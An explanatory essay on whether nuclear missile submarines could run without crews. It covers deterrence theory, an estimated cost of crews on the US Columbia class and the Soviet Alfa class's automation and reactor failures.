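# Nuclear-armed submarines without crews: cost, detection and deterrence

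## What missile submarines are for and why anyone would remove the crew

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads. Six states operate them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India. They value these submarines because an enemy must find one before aiming at it, whereas it can target missile silos and airfields years in advance. Every missile submarine in service has a crew. Some analysts argue that software could replace the crew, and that a boat without bunks, a galley or breathable air would cost less, allowing a navy to keep more of them at sea for longer.

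The reasoning behind missile submarines predates them. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but would now be to avert them, which required a guarantee of retaliation. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND research institute, studied how the United States based its nuclear bombers and pointed out that bombs could not guarantee retaliation if an enemy could destroy them first. Stephan Frühling, a scholar of strategy, retells this history in a chapter of *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent*, edited by Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues (2020). He names the need for weapons to survive an attack, along with considerable rivalry between armed services, as a major reason nuclear states put them on submarines.

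### What happens on a patrol

A missile submarine spends its patrol submerged, trying not to be noticed. It moves slowly, listens for other vessels and for radio messages from its government, and transmits as little as it can, because a transmission may give away its position. Its missiles can be ready throughout the patrol. Russia keeps those on its submarines armed and able to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). At the end of the patrol, the submarine returns to base for maintenance and another takes over.

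Because of this rotation, a navy needs several boats to keep one at sea. Britain has four, with one in overhaul at any given time and at least one always on patrol. The United States has 14 Ohio-class boats with 20 missiles each, and eight to ten are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the single British submarine at sea carries about 40 warheads, each with a yield of up to 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The chapter puts the average American load at four or five warheads per missile, or 80 to 100 on a full submarine. An attacker who destroyed every silo, bomber base and port, and every submarine but one, would still have to expect to lose dozens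 of cities. A government that could find nine submarines out of ten, but could not be sure of finding the tenth, would therefore have good reason not to attack. Britain is more exposed because it has only one submarine on patrol, and an enemy that managed to follow it could threaten the whole British force at sea.

### Second strike and stability

Second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side, "in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back" (quoted in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

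Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike. One attacking missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so a side that fires first may destroy far more weapons than it uses. In a crisis, this puts the other side's leaders under pressure to launch before they lose their missiles, and each side fears that the other will strike out of fear. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely. Strategic stability is broader and means that nuclear states have little reason either to strike first or to race for more arms. Hidden submarines help with both because a first strike cannot destroy them, so their owner need not hurry to use them or build a large surplus of weapons in the expectation of losing most.

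A larger fleet of missile submarines would not automatically make a crisis safer. Schelling's test requires that neither side be able to destroy the other's ability to strike back. A submarine that survives protects its owner's ability to do so, but it threatens the other side's if its missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos. American submarine missiles gained that accuracy after the Cold War, and according to Frühling's chapter in Medcalf and colleagues, only American boats carry enough precise warheads for a campaign against an opponent's nuclear forces. A submarine close to an enemy coast can also hit its targets much sooner than a missile from another continent, which leaves the defender little time to think.

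Putting a missile under water does not make it safe. During the Cold War, the United States built long-range listening systems that could track Soviet submarines in the North Atlantic and the Pacific by the particular tones they emitted. The Soviet Union did not realise how exposed its boats were until the 1970s. It then began to keep them in "bastions" in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where its own ships and aircraft could guard them. A navy that protects its submarines this way relies on escorts as much as on silence, so it would gain less from a boat that is harder to detect.

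### Who depends on them

States differ widely in the share of their nuclear arsenal they assign to submarines. The table uses Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Its last column shows the warheads meant for submarine missiles as a share of the state's whole military stockpile.

| State | Missile submarines | Warheads for their missiles | Share of stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 1,895 | 51% |
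| Russia | 13 | 928 | 21% |
| Britain | 4 | 120 available, 105 stored | all |
| France | 4 | 240 | 83% |
| China | 6 | 72 | 12% |
| India | 3 | 12 | 6% |

The Russian share looks low mainly because Russia owns about 1,800 shorter-range warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count about 704 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads on submarine missiles, or 39 per cent. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the US Navy's missile programmes, told Congress that the Ohio boats carry about 70 per cent of deployed American warheads (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The institute's estimates give 970 out of 1,770, or 55 per cent. Counting only warheads on ballistic missiles, and not bombs and cruise missiles for aircraft, gives 970 out of 1,370, or 71 per cent, which is close to Wolfe's figure.

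China and India are newer to missile submarine patrols. China's boats patrol almost continuously and may carry nuclear warheads while doing so. India may have begun to send out a single armed boat occasionally.

Three other states have or want nuclear weapons on submarines but do not yet have a missile submarine in the sense used here. Israel probably has nuclear cruise missiles for its diesel-electric boats, and Pakistan is developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines. In December 2025, North Korea released photographs of what it calls an 8,700-ton nuclear-powered submarine, still inside its construction hall. 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) judged the pictures credible and identified five to ten probable missile tubes. The Maritime Executive's *North Korea Unveils Its First Nuclear Powered Submarine* reports that trial launches may be years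 away.

The states that depend most on submarines may not be the most tempted to remove the crew. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to accept riskier automation the more they fear losing their weapons in a first strike. On that reasoning, the United States, which is confident it could retaliate after a first strike, would gain little from removing the crew and would risk an accident, whereas a state with a small or exposed arsenal might accept the danger. This is a prediction from theory, and no state has yet tested it with a missile submarine.

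### What the crew does, and what "autonomous" can mean

The crew runs the reactor and propulsion machinery and makes repairs at sea, far from any dockyard. Sonar operators judge whether a faint noise is a trawler, a whale or a vessel hunting the submarine. The crew also guards the warheads, so anyone trying to steal or tamper with them would have to get past armed sailors. Officers check that a launch order is genuine and carry it out. They have to ensure both that the weapons always work when ordered and that they are never launched without an order.

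People often confuse three things when they talk about an "autonomous nuclear submarine", and a navy could have any one of them without the others. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard, though a person ashore may be steering it. An autonomous boat can carry out a task, such as holding its depth or avoiding a ship, without a person instructing it during the task, and it may have a full crew. An autonomous decision to launch means that software decides to fire.

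The Soviet Union's land-based Perimeter system was designed to automate much of the decision to launch nuclear missiles, but it did not involve uncrewed vessels. Accounts by former Soviet officers differ, and some deny that it ever entered service. As Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait for a set time and then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. A person still had to take the last step, which was to launch rockets that would broadcast launch codes to the silos. Conversely, a navy could design an uncrewed submarine to launch its missiles only on a national leader's order.

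Horowitz and his co-authors doubt that the separation would hold in practice. They think leaders who send an uncrewed platform on patrol with nuclear weapons have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to radio links and onboard automation. That seems too strong, because software that only checks whether an order is genuine does not decide whether to start a war. But if the software accepts a false order, the result is the same as if it had made that decision.

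An uncrewed launch platform also differs from an uncrewed delivery vehicle. A launch platform, such as a submarine, a bomber or a missile truck, goes on patrol and comes home. A delivery vehicle, such as a missile, a bomb or a torpedo, carries the warhead one way to the target. Delivery vehicles have long been uncrewed, and a ballistic missile steers itself from the moment it leaves the tube. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with its own reactor, is also a delivery vehicle. Launch platforms for nuclear weapons have always had people aboard or in charge of them on the spot. A delivery vehicle normally leaves only after somebody has decided to use it, while an uncrewed missile submarine would carry its warheads for months before any such decision and could be recalled during that time. A torpedo that could loiter and wait for a final order would have features of both.

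### The argument for taking the crew out

The case for an uncrewed missile submarine runs as a chain:

1. With nobody aboard, a submarine needs no life support: no air plant, fresh water, galley or bunks.
2. Without all that, the hull can be smaller.
3. A smaller hull costs less.
4. For the same money a navy can therefore buy more boats, and each can stay out longer because no crew has to come home.
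5. An enemy will find it harder to destroy many boats at sea than a few.

Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar appeal in uncrewed aircraft. Pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A poorer nuclear state might also see a drone as a cheaper bomber. But they warn that the cheaper aircraft is unlikely to survive as well as the expensive one, and this warning applies to submarines too.

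Removing the crew may not make a missile submarine much smaller or cheaper. The missiles, reactor and propulsion take up the same room whether or not anyone is aboard, so if they fill most of the hull, removing the crew's quarters saves little space. Even a smaller submarine may not be cheaper, because machinery that nobody can repair at sea has to be more reliable or have built-in spares.

Cheaper hulls would not by themselves produce a larger force, because the boats also need missiles. Wolfe told Congress that making more of the current American submarine missile is impractical because parts are obsolete and the industrial base is weak. He said its successor will not reach the fleet until 2039. Before that, the navy could arm more boats only by putting fewer missiles in each. Spreading the same missiles across more boats could still be worth the money because it would make them harder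 to destroy, but it would not add firepower.

The British record on longer patrols gives some support to the argument for removing the crew. British patrols have reportedly grown from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years, and Kristensen and Korda note that this may have contributed to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems. But patrols grew because maintenance on the ageing boats ran late, leaving fewer fit to take over. An uncrewed fleet would avoid crew exhaustion but might well face the same maintenance delays.

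The last step in the argument, that a larger force is more likely to survive, holds only if the boats fail independently. Suppose an enemy has an even chance of finding and sinking any given boat, and that one success makes the next no likelier. It would then destroy a force of four boats one time in 16, and a force of ten about one time in a thousand. Suppose there is also a one-in-twenty chance that all the boats share a flaw, such as a software fault or a telltale sound, that loses them all at once. The chance of losing the whole force is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ, where *q* is the chance of the shared flaw, *p* is the chance of losing any one boat without it, and *n* is the number of boats. That comes to 11 per cent for four boats and 5 per cent for ten, and buying more boats cannot bring it below 5 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but any risk of a shared flaw, which engineers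 call a common-mode failure, sets a similar limit. Crewed submarines of one class also share a design, but their crews can sometimes notice a fault and work around it.

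## What the crew costs on an American missile submarine

The United States is building a new missile submarine, the Columbia class, and publishes enough of its budget for a rough estimate of what the crew adds to the cost. Twelve Columbias will replace the 14 Ohio-class boats. Each will be 171 metres long and 13 metres across, and will displace about 21,000 tonnes submerged (Gossrow, 2026, *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*). Each will carry 16 missiles and about 155 people, and run for 42 years on one load of reactor fuel.

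### The price of a boat

The navy's 2026 budget request gives the cost of the first three boats, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) divides that cost into plans and construction. The first boat, the District of Columbia, costs far more than the others because the navy charges most of the design work for a new class to its first boat.

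| Boat | Plans ($bn) | Construction ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| Second | 1.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| Third | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.5 |

The service quotes an official August 2024 estimate of $126.5 billion in 2025 dollars for the whole programme, including $16.7 billion for research and development. That is about $10.5 billion a boat. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projected that buying the 12 boats alone would cost $123 billion in 2024 dollars, 16 per cent more than the navy's figure of $106 billion. Costs have risen since, and the Government Accountability Office's 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* found the programme close to the maximum price per boat allowed without special approval.

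In July 2026 the Defense Department ordered five more boats, bringing the number under contract to seven. The main builder, General Dynamics Electric Boat, said its award for those five was worth $29.5 billion, according to Seapower's *US Sub Building to Advance Under New $76.6B Contracts* (2026). That is $5.9 billion a boat, well below the $9.6 billion construction cost in the table. Most of the difference is probably equipment that the navy buys separately, such as the reactor, and material that it ordered earlier. The White House asked for $15.2 billion for the class for 2027, up from $9.3 billion the year before (Defense One, 2026). Congress had not passed the 2027 defence appropriation by early September.

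In July 2025 the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contract, and the programme's official delivery estimate became March 2029. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the navy's submarine programmes, said that at the pace of early 2026 the remaining work would have taken about four years. The yard doubled its weekly output by 20 July and has since reached nearly two and a half times the earlier pace, so Gossrow considers delivery in 2028 possible again. The navy still plans to have the boat ready for operations in October 2030.

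Little of this trouble has to do with the crew. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service report a shortage of welders, late turbine generators, a late bow section, and design instructions that left out electrical work and the holes for pipes. An uncrewed submarine would need the same welds and turbines, and probably more wiring. The navy's Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a railway carriage, ran about five years late, partly because its pressure vessels were hard to build.

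A submarine's size does not closely follow the size of its crew. A Columbia is larger than an Ohio, although it has roughly the same number of crew and only 16 missile tubes to the Ohio's 24. The growth is more likely due to new machinery, such as its all-electric drive and a reactor that never needs refuelling.

### What the price leaves out

The missiles are an additional cost. According to Wolfe, the navy will move missiles from retiring Ohio boats to the first eight Columbias, beginning in 2030, and then replace them with a new version between 2039 and 2049. The later Columbias will therefore need new missiles. Every $50 million in the price of a missile adds $800 million to the cost of a boat with a full load of 16, whether or not the boat has a crew.

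Shipyards and bases add to the cost. American yards now take nine to ten years to build a submarine or destroyer, up from five to six in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (2026). Between 2018 and 2024 the navy received more than $2.6 billion to strengthen its submarine suppliers. The Government Accountability Office has asked the Pentagon to work out the full cost of enlarging the industry enough to build one Columbia and two attack submarines a year. The bases where the navy loads the missiles, at Bangor in Washington state and Kings Bay in Georgia, have buildings due for renewal after 30 years. An uncrewed fleet would still need the magazines, cranes and armed guards there, but could do without some of the housing and classrooms.

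The sailors' pay comes from a separate part of the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) excludes personnel, operations and maintenance from its figures for weapon systems. Nobody can therefore work out the cost of a crew from the price of a submarine, which would not fall if the navy cut only the payroll.

### What 155 people need

A person doing light work uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so the whole crew needs about 130 kilograms. A nuclear submarine makes this oxygen by using an electric current to split purified water into oxygen and hydrogen. The oxygen goes into the ventilation and the hydrogen goes overboard. With ordinary equipment, this takes around 35 kilowatts of continuous power. The boat also carries stored oxygen and chemical candles that release oxygen when lit, in case the oxygen equipment fails.

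Carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem. Each person breathes out about a kilogram a day. If the boat holds 10,000 cubic metres of air, the gas would build up by nearly one percentage point a day without scrubbers. The crew would have headaches within a few days and be in danger within a week. Scrubbers blow the air through a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated, and compressors then push the gas out against the pressure of the sea. Other equipment burns off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and filters remove cooking fumes and vapours from oils and refrigerants.

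The submarine makes fresh water by distilling seawater or forcing it through a membrane. The crew uses about 15 tonnes a day for drinking, cooking and washing, or 100 litres a person. Without a crew, the water plant could be smaller, but the submarine would still need one because the steam machinery also uses very pure water. At rest, the crew gives off about 15 kilowatts of heat, or 100 watts a person, but the electronics give off far more and would still need chilled water.

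Each person's food weighs roughly two kilograms a day with its packaging, so a 75-day patrol starts with more than 20 tonnes of it, much of it frozen. The crew also needs a galley, a mess, bunks, showers, lavatories, a laundry and somewhere to treat the sick. It needs corridors and ladders, and enough room around each pump for somebody to reach it with a spanner. For emergencies, the submarine has escape chambers, escape suits, hatches that a rescue vehicle can dock with, and air lines that supply breathing masks if there is smoke.

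An uncrewed hull would need none of the escape equipment. Because nobody inside would need to breathe, the navy could also fill it with nitrogen, in which ordinary fires do not burn. Fire is one of the main dangers that a crew trains to fight, so preventing it would remove part of the need for a crew.

### The crew's share of power and space

Rachel Pawling, who teaches naval architecture at University College London, estimates that more than 30 per cent of the power a submarine uses for purposes other than propulsion goes to supporting the crew, including life support, lighting and frozen food. Her estimate appears in Covert Shores' *Russian Navy Nuclear-Powered combat AUVs*, an article by the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton. It is a round figure for submarines in general, with no published breakdown. The share could be lower on a Columbia, which is more than twice the size of an American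 attack submarine but carries only slightly more people.

The 30 per cent applies to the hotel load, which is the power a vessel uses for everything except propulsion. If the hotel load is two megawatts, a plausible round number for a large submarine, the crew's share would be 600 kilowatts or more. Making oxygen, removing carbon dioxide and producing fresh water probably use about 100 kilowatts of that, and fans, cooling, lights, hot water, ovens and freezers use the rest.

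How much this saving matters depends on the boat's power source. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a boat that needs full power for 20 knots needs only about one sixty-fourth of it for 5 knots. On a slow patrol, the hotel load may well be larger than the power for propulsion, and cutting it by 30 per cent would let a battery-powered boat stay under water a good deal longer. A Columbia's reactor has to be powerful enough for top speed, which takes tens of megawatts, so saving 600 kilowatts would hardly change its size. The saving would stretch the fuel a little, though the boat already carries enough for its whole life, and it would allow the navy to switch off some noisy machinery.

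The navy could use a smaller reactor only if it also accepted a slower boat, so Sutton expects an uncrewed nuclear submarine to be slower. He also expects it to be noisier, because a small hull has less room for sound-absorbing layers. If he is right, part of the saving that people credit to removing the crew would come from buying a slower, noisier submarine.

The volume the crew takes up is harder to estimate. If living quarters, stores, air plant and passages take up 10 to 20 cubic metres a person, a crew of 155 needs 1,550 to 3,100 cubic metres, or 7.5 to 15 per cent of the volume a Columbia displaces. A designer could not cut all of it. The missiles stand upright and are about as tall as the hull is wide, so the boat could become shorter but hardly narrower. On the Ohio class, many of the bunks are between the missile tubes, where removing them would leave empty space without making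 the hull smaller.

Weight also makes it hard to remove the living quarters. A submerged boat must weigh as much as the water it displaces, and living quarters are mostly air, so they help hold up the reactor, the missiles and the thick steel around them. Removing a thousand cubic metres of bunks and corridors takes away about a thousand tonnes of lift but much less weight. Thinner reactor shielding might make up some of the difference, since nobody would sleep nearby, but dockyard workers would still need protection when they went in.

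### What the navy would save

American missile submarines have two crews each, called Blue and Gold, which alternate so that the boat can spend more time at sea. Removing the people from one boat therefore takes about 310 off the payroll. This estimate assumes that a sailor costs $150,000 a year, including housing, health care and pension, which is a round number and not an official rate. The two crews then cost $46.5 million a year, or just under $2 billion over 42 years, which is less than a fifth of the boat's purchase price. The 42-year total would be $1.3 billion at $100,000 per sailor and $3.3 billion at $250,000.

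A shorter hull adds to the saving. If construction cost falls in proportion to volume, a reduction of 7.5 to 15 per cent saves $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion of the third boat's $9.6 billion. But bunks and corridors surely cost less to build than a reactor compartment or a sonar. If they cost half the average per cubic metre, the lower figure drops to about $0.4 billion, so a fair range is $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion.

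Removing the crew also adds costs, because machinery has to do their work. A sailor can tighten a leaking joint or bypass a broken valve. Without a crew, the boat needs a second valve, a motor to turn it, and sensors to detect that the first has failed. Sutton rightly points out that some of the repairs a crew does at sea are to the systems that keep the crew alive, so an uncrewed boat would have less to go wrong. But it would still have pumps, turbines and generators, which are hard to duplicate cheaply. The Columbia's turbine generators were more than two years late, and about 70 per cent of the critical suppliers for American submarines are the only firms making their parts. If the extra machinery adds 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of construction, that comes to $0.5 billion to $1 billion a boat.

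The navy would also need more people ashore to monitor the boats and do the maintenance that crews now do on patrol or in port. Remote monitoring is less useful for a missile submarine than for an aircraft or a power station, because a submarine on patrol transmits as little as it can. The staff ashore would learn about many faults only after the boat came home. Between 50 and 150 extra people for each boat, at the same $150,000, would cost $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion over the boat's life.

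The navy would also have to develop a reactor plant and software that can run for months without help. Sutton thinks the West would need a completely new reactor project, because navies designed their present reactors for crewed boats. The Columbia's software builds on that of the Virginia-class attack submarine. The Government Accountability Office notes that the programme has no plans for a "digital twin", a running computer model of the boat's key systems that helps engineers find design flaws early. Without a crew to make up for such flaws, engineers would have to find them beforehand by testing the software against faults that may never have happened on a real submarine. If all this development cost $3.6 billion to $9.6 billion, or roughly a fifth to a little over half of what the navy is spending on research and development for the Columbia, it would add $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion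 to the cost of each of 12 boats.

| Item, per boat over 42 years | Assumption | Effect ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| No crews to pay | 310 sailors at $150,000 a year | saves 2.0 |
| Shorter hull | 7.5 to 15% less volume | saves 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Duplicate machinery | 5 to 10% of construction cost | costs 0.5 to 1.0 |
| More staff ashore | 50 to 150 people at $150,000 a year | costs 0.3 to 0.9 |
| New reactor plant and software | $3.6bn to $9.6bn across 12 boats | costs 0.3 to 0.8 |
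| Net result | all of the above, unrounded | from a loss of 0.4 to a saving of 2.3 |

The middle of that range is a saving of about $1 billion a boat. Across the class, that would come to about $11 billion, enough to buy one more submarine but not its missiles. Even the best case saves less than a fifth of the roughly $12.5 billion it costs to buy and crew one Columbia. If sailors cost more, at $250,000 each, the net saving would rise to between $0.3 billion and $3.4 billion. But the navy would pay for the machinery and software at the start and save on wages over four decades. Discounting the wages by 2 per cent a year lowers the range to between a loss of $0.7 billion and a saving of $1.8 billion.

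Most of these inputs are guesses that a designer with the real drawings could replace. The conclusion is less uncertain than the inputs because the crew's wages are small compared with the cost of the submarine. To make the submarine much cheaper, the navy would have to change its missiles, reactor or speed, and it could do any of those with a crew aboard.

Automating some posts could also save on wages without removing the whole crew. A post staffed day and night takes about three people in each crew, so automating one frees six sailors across the boat's two crews. At $150,000 a year each, those sailors cost about $38 million over the life of the boat, and any reliable machine that does the job for less is worth buying. The air plant, galley and escape chambers can shrink with the crew, but the boat needs them as long as anyone is aboard.

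### How long a crew can stay at sea

A submarine's reactor can run for years, and its air and water plants can run for as long as they have power, so food and fatigue are the limits that the crew puts on a patrol. Food is the easier limit to extend. British patrols of up to 200 days show that a navy can make its food last a long time. Food for 155 people for 200 days would weigh about 62 tonnes, a trivial load for a Columbia, but it would be hard to fit into storerooms and freezers designed for a shorter patrol.

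Fatigue is harder to solve with engineering. Sailors stand watches around the clock, and between watches they make repairs and run drills. Tired people make mistakes, and a small crew has fewer people to relieve them. Sutton contrasts American and British submarines, whose crews of over 100 can handle emergencies and keep the boat at sea for months, with Russian attack submarines, which have more automation and smaller crews. The Russian boats generally spend less time at sea because fatigue and maintenance under way remain a problem. Halving a crew may therefore shorten a patrol, since fewer people must do the same work.

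Removing the crew would end both limits, and the gain could be worth more than the net saving of about $11 billion across the class. The navy wants ten Columbias always available for operations, with two more in long overhauls. If each available boat spends 75 days at sea and then 35 in port, close to the present American pattern, it is at sea 68 per cent of the time, and ten boats keep about seven on patrol. An uncrewed boat that could stay out for 180 days and still needed only 35 in port would be at sea 84 per cent of the time, so eight would do nearly the work of ten crewed boats. The navy could then save about $20 billion by having two fewer submarines, or keep all ten available and have more than eight at sea.

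That gain depends on the time in port staying at 35 days. American submarines already swap crews between patrols, so they don't have to wait for a crew to rest, and the time in port goes mostly to repairs, supplies and checks. An uncrewed boat would return after 180 days with all its faults unrepaired, because nobody would be aboard to fix them. If its time in port grew in proportion to its time at sea, to 84 days, it would spend 68 per cent of its time at sea, the same as a crewed boat.

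## The Soviet Alfa class, built to run with a very small crew

The Soviet Project 705, which NATO called the Alfa class, is the fullest test so far of replacing submariners with machinery on a nuclear-powered boat. The Alfa was a small, very fast attack submarine built to hunt ships and other submarines, and it carried no ballistic missiles. Soviet yards completed seven between 1971 and 1981. Each had a crew of about 31, compared with around 100 on a NATO submarine at the time, according to Covert Shores' *Russian ALFA Class interceptor submarine*. The designers had hoped for a far smaller crew.

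### How a crew of 12 became 31

A design bureau in Leningrad, later called Malakhit, began work on the submarine in the late 1950s. Military Review's *"Goldfish" of project 705*, an article that draws on the memoirs of designers and commanders, traces the idea to the engineer A. B. Petrov. He wanted a boat simple enough to automate easily, with one hull, three compartments, one turbine and one propeller shaft. Some early sketches assumed a crew of six or seven, about as many as a strategic bomber carried. The Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class*, a history by the Russian researcher Igor Sutyagin, describes a first proposal for a crew of nine officers and three warrant officers. The government decree approving the project in June 1960 limited the crew to 15.

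In 1961 the designers recalculated the workload and raised the crew to 18. The first boat had 27. The need to work in shifts explains most of the growth, though Covert Shores attributes it to the navy's requirements. The first boat's commander recalled that seven operators ran it in normal cruising. Three shifts of seven require 21 people, which leaves six for the captain, the cook and everyone else. A crew of 12 could have filled only four posts around the clock, with nobody left for other jobs.

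The navy added the last four crew members because of what happened in trials. Three were warrant officers who would walk round the compartments checking for trouble, and the fourth was a torpedoman who would watch the automatic loading gear and step in if it failed. Evidently the closed-circuit television already installed in the compartments where nobody worked had not been enough.

The American intelligence analyst Thamm (2007), in *The ALFA SSN*, judged that the Soviet Union could have made the Alfa so small only by automating it. Other requirements still made the boat larger than planned. Even with 12 people aboard, the designers could not fit reliable machinery for 40 knots into the 1,500 tons they wanted. They cut the reactor shielding to save weight and still could not get below 1,900 tons. The navy then insisted on a second hull around the first, because the boats would sail from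 Arctic bases and operate far from help. After the yard had started the first boat, the navy also asked for three more bulkheads, and the builders had to bend one of them around equipment they could no longer move. The finished submarine displaced 2,310 tons on the surface, and most of the growth came from the requirements for speed and protection against flooding.

Malakhit also sketched a version of about 4,200 tons with a single row of ballistic missiles, and proposed it in 1963 and 1964 in competition with other bureaus' designs. It lost, so the navy never tried this degree of automation on a missile submarine.

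### What the machinery did

The crew lived and worked in one of the six compartments, with all the main controls in a single room. The helmsman steered with two joysticks. An engineer beside him worked the ballast tanks and pumps, watched the empty compartments on television and could seal the hatches between them. A second engineer ran the reactor and turbine, and could set their power over a wide range with one handwheel. A third managed the electricity supply. Hydraulic gear loaded the torpedoes. A computer called Akkord combined sonar with weapon control and prepared torpedo settings for up to three targets. It performed about 100,000 operations a second, and its programs had to fit into 40K of memory.

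Much of the Alfa's automation was remote control, in which a person decided when a motor should turn a valve. One engineer could do the work of several, but an uncrewed submarine would also need software to do that engineer's job.

The staff of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, thought that so few people could not operate a nuclear submarine. Thamm recalls that they also considered it irresponsible to automate its vital controls. Small crews did operate the Alfas, but some Soviet officers came to agree about the automation. Admiral A. P. Mikhailovsky, whose flotilla received the boats, went to sea in one, K-123. In memoirs that Military Review quotes, he complained that the crew could not switch many systems to manual control, and that a blown fuse could leave the boat out of control.

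### A reactor that had to stay hot

Most submarine reactors use water to carry heat away from the nuclear fuel, and keep it under high pressure so that it does not boil. The Alfa used a molten mixture of lead and bismuth instead. Pumps pushed the metal through the reactor core to a steam generator, where it heated water through the walls of steel tubes, and the steam drove the turbine. The mixture does not boil until about 1,670°C, so the reactor could run hot at low pressure, and the plant was small for its power. It could also raise its power quickly, which the designers wanted because they expected the submarine to outrun torpedoes.

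The drawback was that the metal solidifies at about 125°C. If a crew shut down the reactor in port, the metal would gradually cool and block the circuit unless something else heated it. The navy therefore built a plant at Zapadnaya Litsa, the boats' Arctic base, to send steam through heating pipes around the reactor circuit, and a frigate and a barracks barge supplied more steam. Relying on outside steam was dangerous, and according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Remarkable Alfa*, crews usually left the reactors running at low power in port. Either way, someone had to watch a reactor or a boiler every day the submarine was in port.

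Shore staff also had to control the amount of oxygen in the metal. Too much produced solid lead oxide, which could clog the core, and too little left the steel unprotected. In one test reported in *Small power and heat generation systems on the basis of propulsion* (2000), an International Atomic Energy Agency conference volume, metal at 650°C with too little oxygen ate through a five-millimetre pipe wall in about 20 hours. According to Toshinsky's *The First in the World Reactor with Lead-Bismuth Coolant (Facility 27/VT)* (2018), engineers understood how serious the problem was only after lead oxide wrecked a reactor on an earlier submarine, K-27, in 1968. By the time they had developed equipment to deal with it, the Alfas were almost complete, so technicians had to keep some of the equipment ashore and connect it to each boat once a year.

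Toshinsky, who works at the institute that led the development of these reactors, now considers the rule that the metal must be kept liquid unjustified. The metal hardly changes volume as it solidifies, and it is soft when solid. Engineers devised a slow heating schedule to melt the metal and tested it on K-27's other reactor, which had been frozen for a long time, but the navy retired the Alfas without using the schedule on them. Covert Shores says a frozen reactor could never run again. Toshinsky's evidence is more direct, but one trial on a reactor that was out of service doesn't show that a fleet could use the method routinely.

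### Two reactor failures

K-64, the first Alfa, joined the fleet on the last day of 1971. One of its engineers recalled that two of the three coolant loops and two of the three air compressors did not work, and that the reactor could produce at most a third of its power. The submarine broke down for good in April 1972, according to Navypedia's *K-64 nuclear powered attack submarines*. Steam had escaped from badly welded heating pipes, condensed, picked up chlorides from the insulation and dripped onto the coolant pipes, which cracked. The compartment was too cramped for anyone to repair them. Mikhailovsky remembered that metal solidified in the circuit and would not melt again.

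The choice of coolant contributed to this failure, because the leaking pipes were there to keep the coolant from solidifying. The reactor's developers, writing in the IAEA volume, conclude that the coolant was not a factor. Haste also played a part. Troyanov, Toshinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Lead-bismuth cooled reactors*, blame the early failures on strict deadlines that left almost no time for research.

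The second failure, on K-123 in 1982, began when copper from a water filter corroded the steam generator's tubes. Steam leaked into the metal circuit, where a condenser turned it back into water. The operator drained the condenser several times and then stopped, for reasons the developers call unclear, and the pressure rose. Somebody had also left open a valve that protected a small pressure gauge. The gauge burst, and about 150 litres of radioactive metal ran into a part of the reactor compartment that people used. Tests showed that nobody had taken in more than a tenth of the permitted amount of polonium, a radioactive element that forms when bismuth passes through a reactor. The navy replaced the whole compartment, and K-123 was out of service for almost nine years.

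A larger crew might not have prevented either failure. On K-123, an automatic drain would have done better than the operator, and the developers specify one for their later reactors.

### Service record and cost

Covert Shores reports that such a small crew could not do many maintenance tasks at sea. The navy therefore kept the Alfas in port most of the time, ready to rush out and intercept an enemy, although the 1960 decree had asked for 50 days' endurance. Former officers of the class defended it in a 2006 letter, saying the boats were ready for use at least 80 per cent of the time. Both accounts can be true, since a submarine at the pier with its reactor running counts as ready. Readiness at the pier would not be enough for a missile submarine, which has to hide. One signatory of the letter, Captain V. A. Dolgov, wrote elsewhere that the fleet had received boats with a full range of design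 flaws.

The Alfas could be formidable at sea. K-463 followed a foreign missile submarine for more than 20 hours using active sonar, which sends out sound pulses that the other crew can hear. But the boats became hard to maintain. Spare parts ran out, including bearings for the turbine generators, and by the late 1980s the active sonar had failed on almost every boat. The Alfas used their own versions of standard torpedoes, and all of these had expired by the time K-123 returned to service in the early 1990s, so it could carry only mines. The other boats had retired by then, and K-123 followed in 1996.

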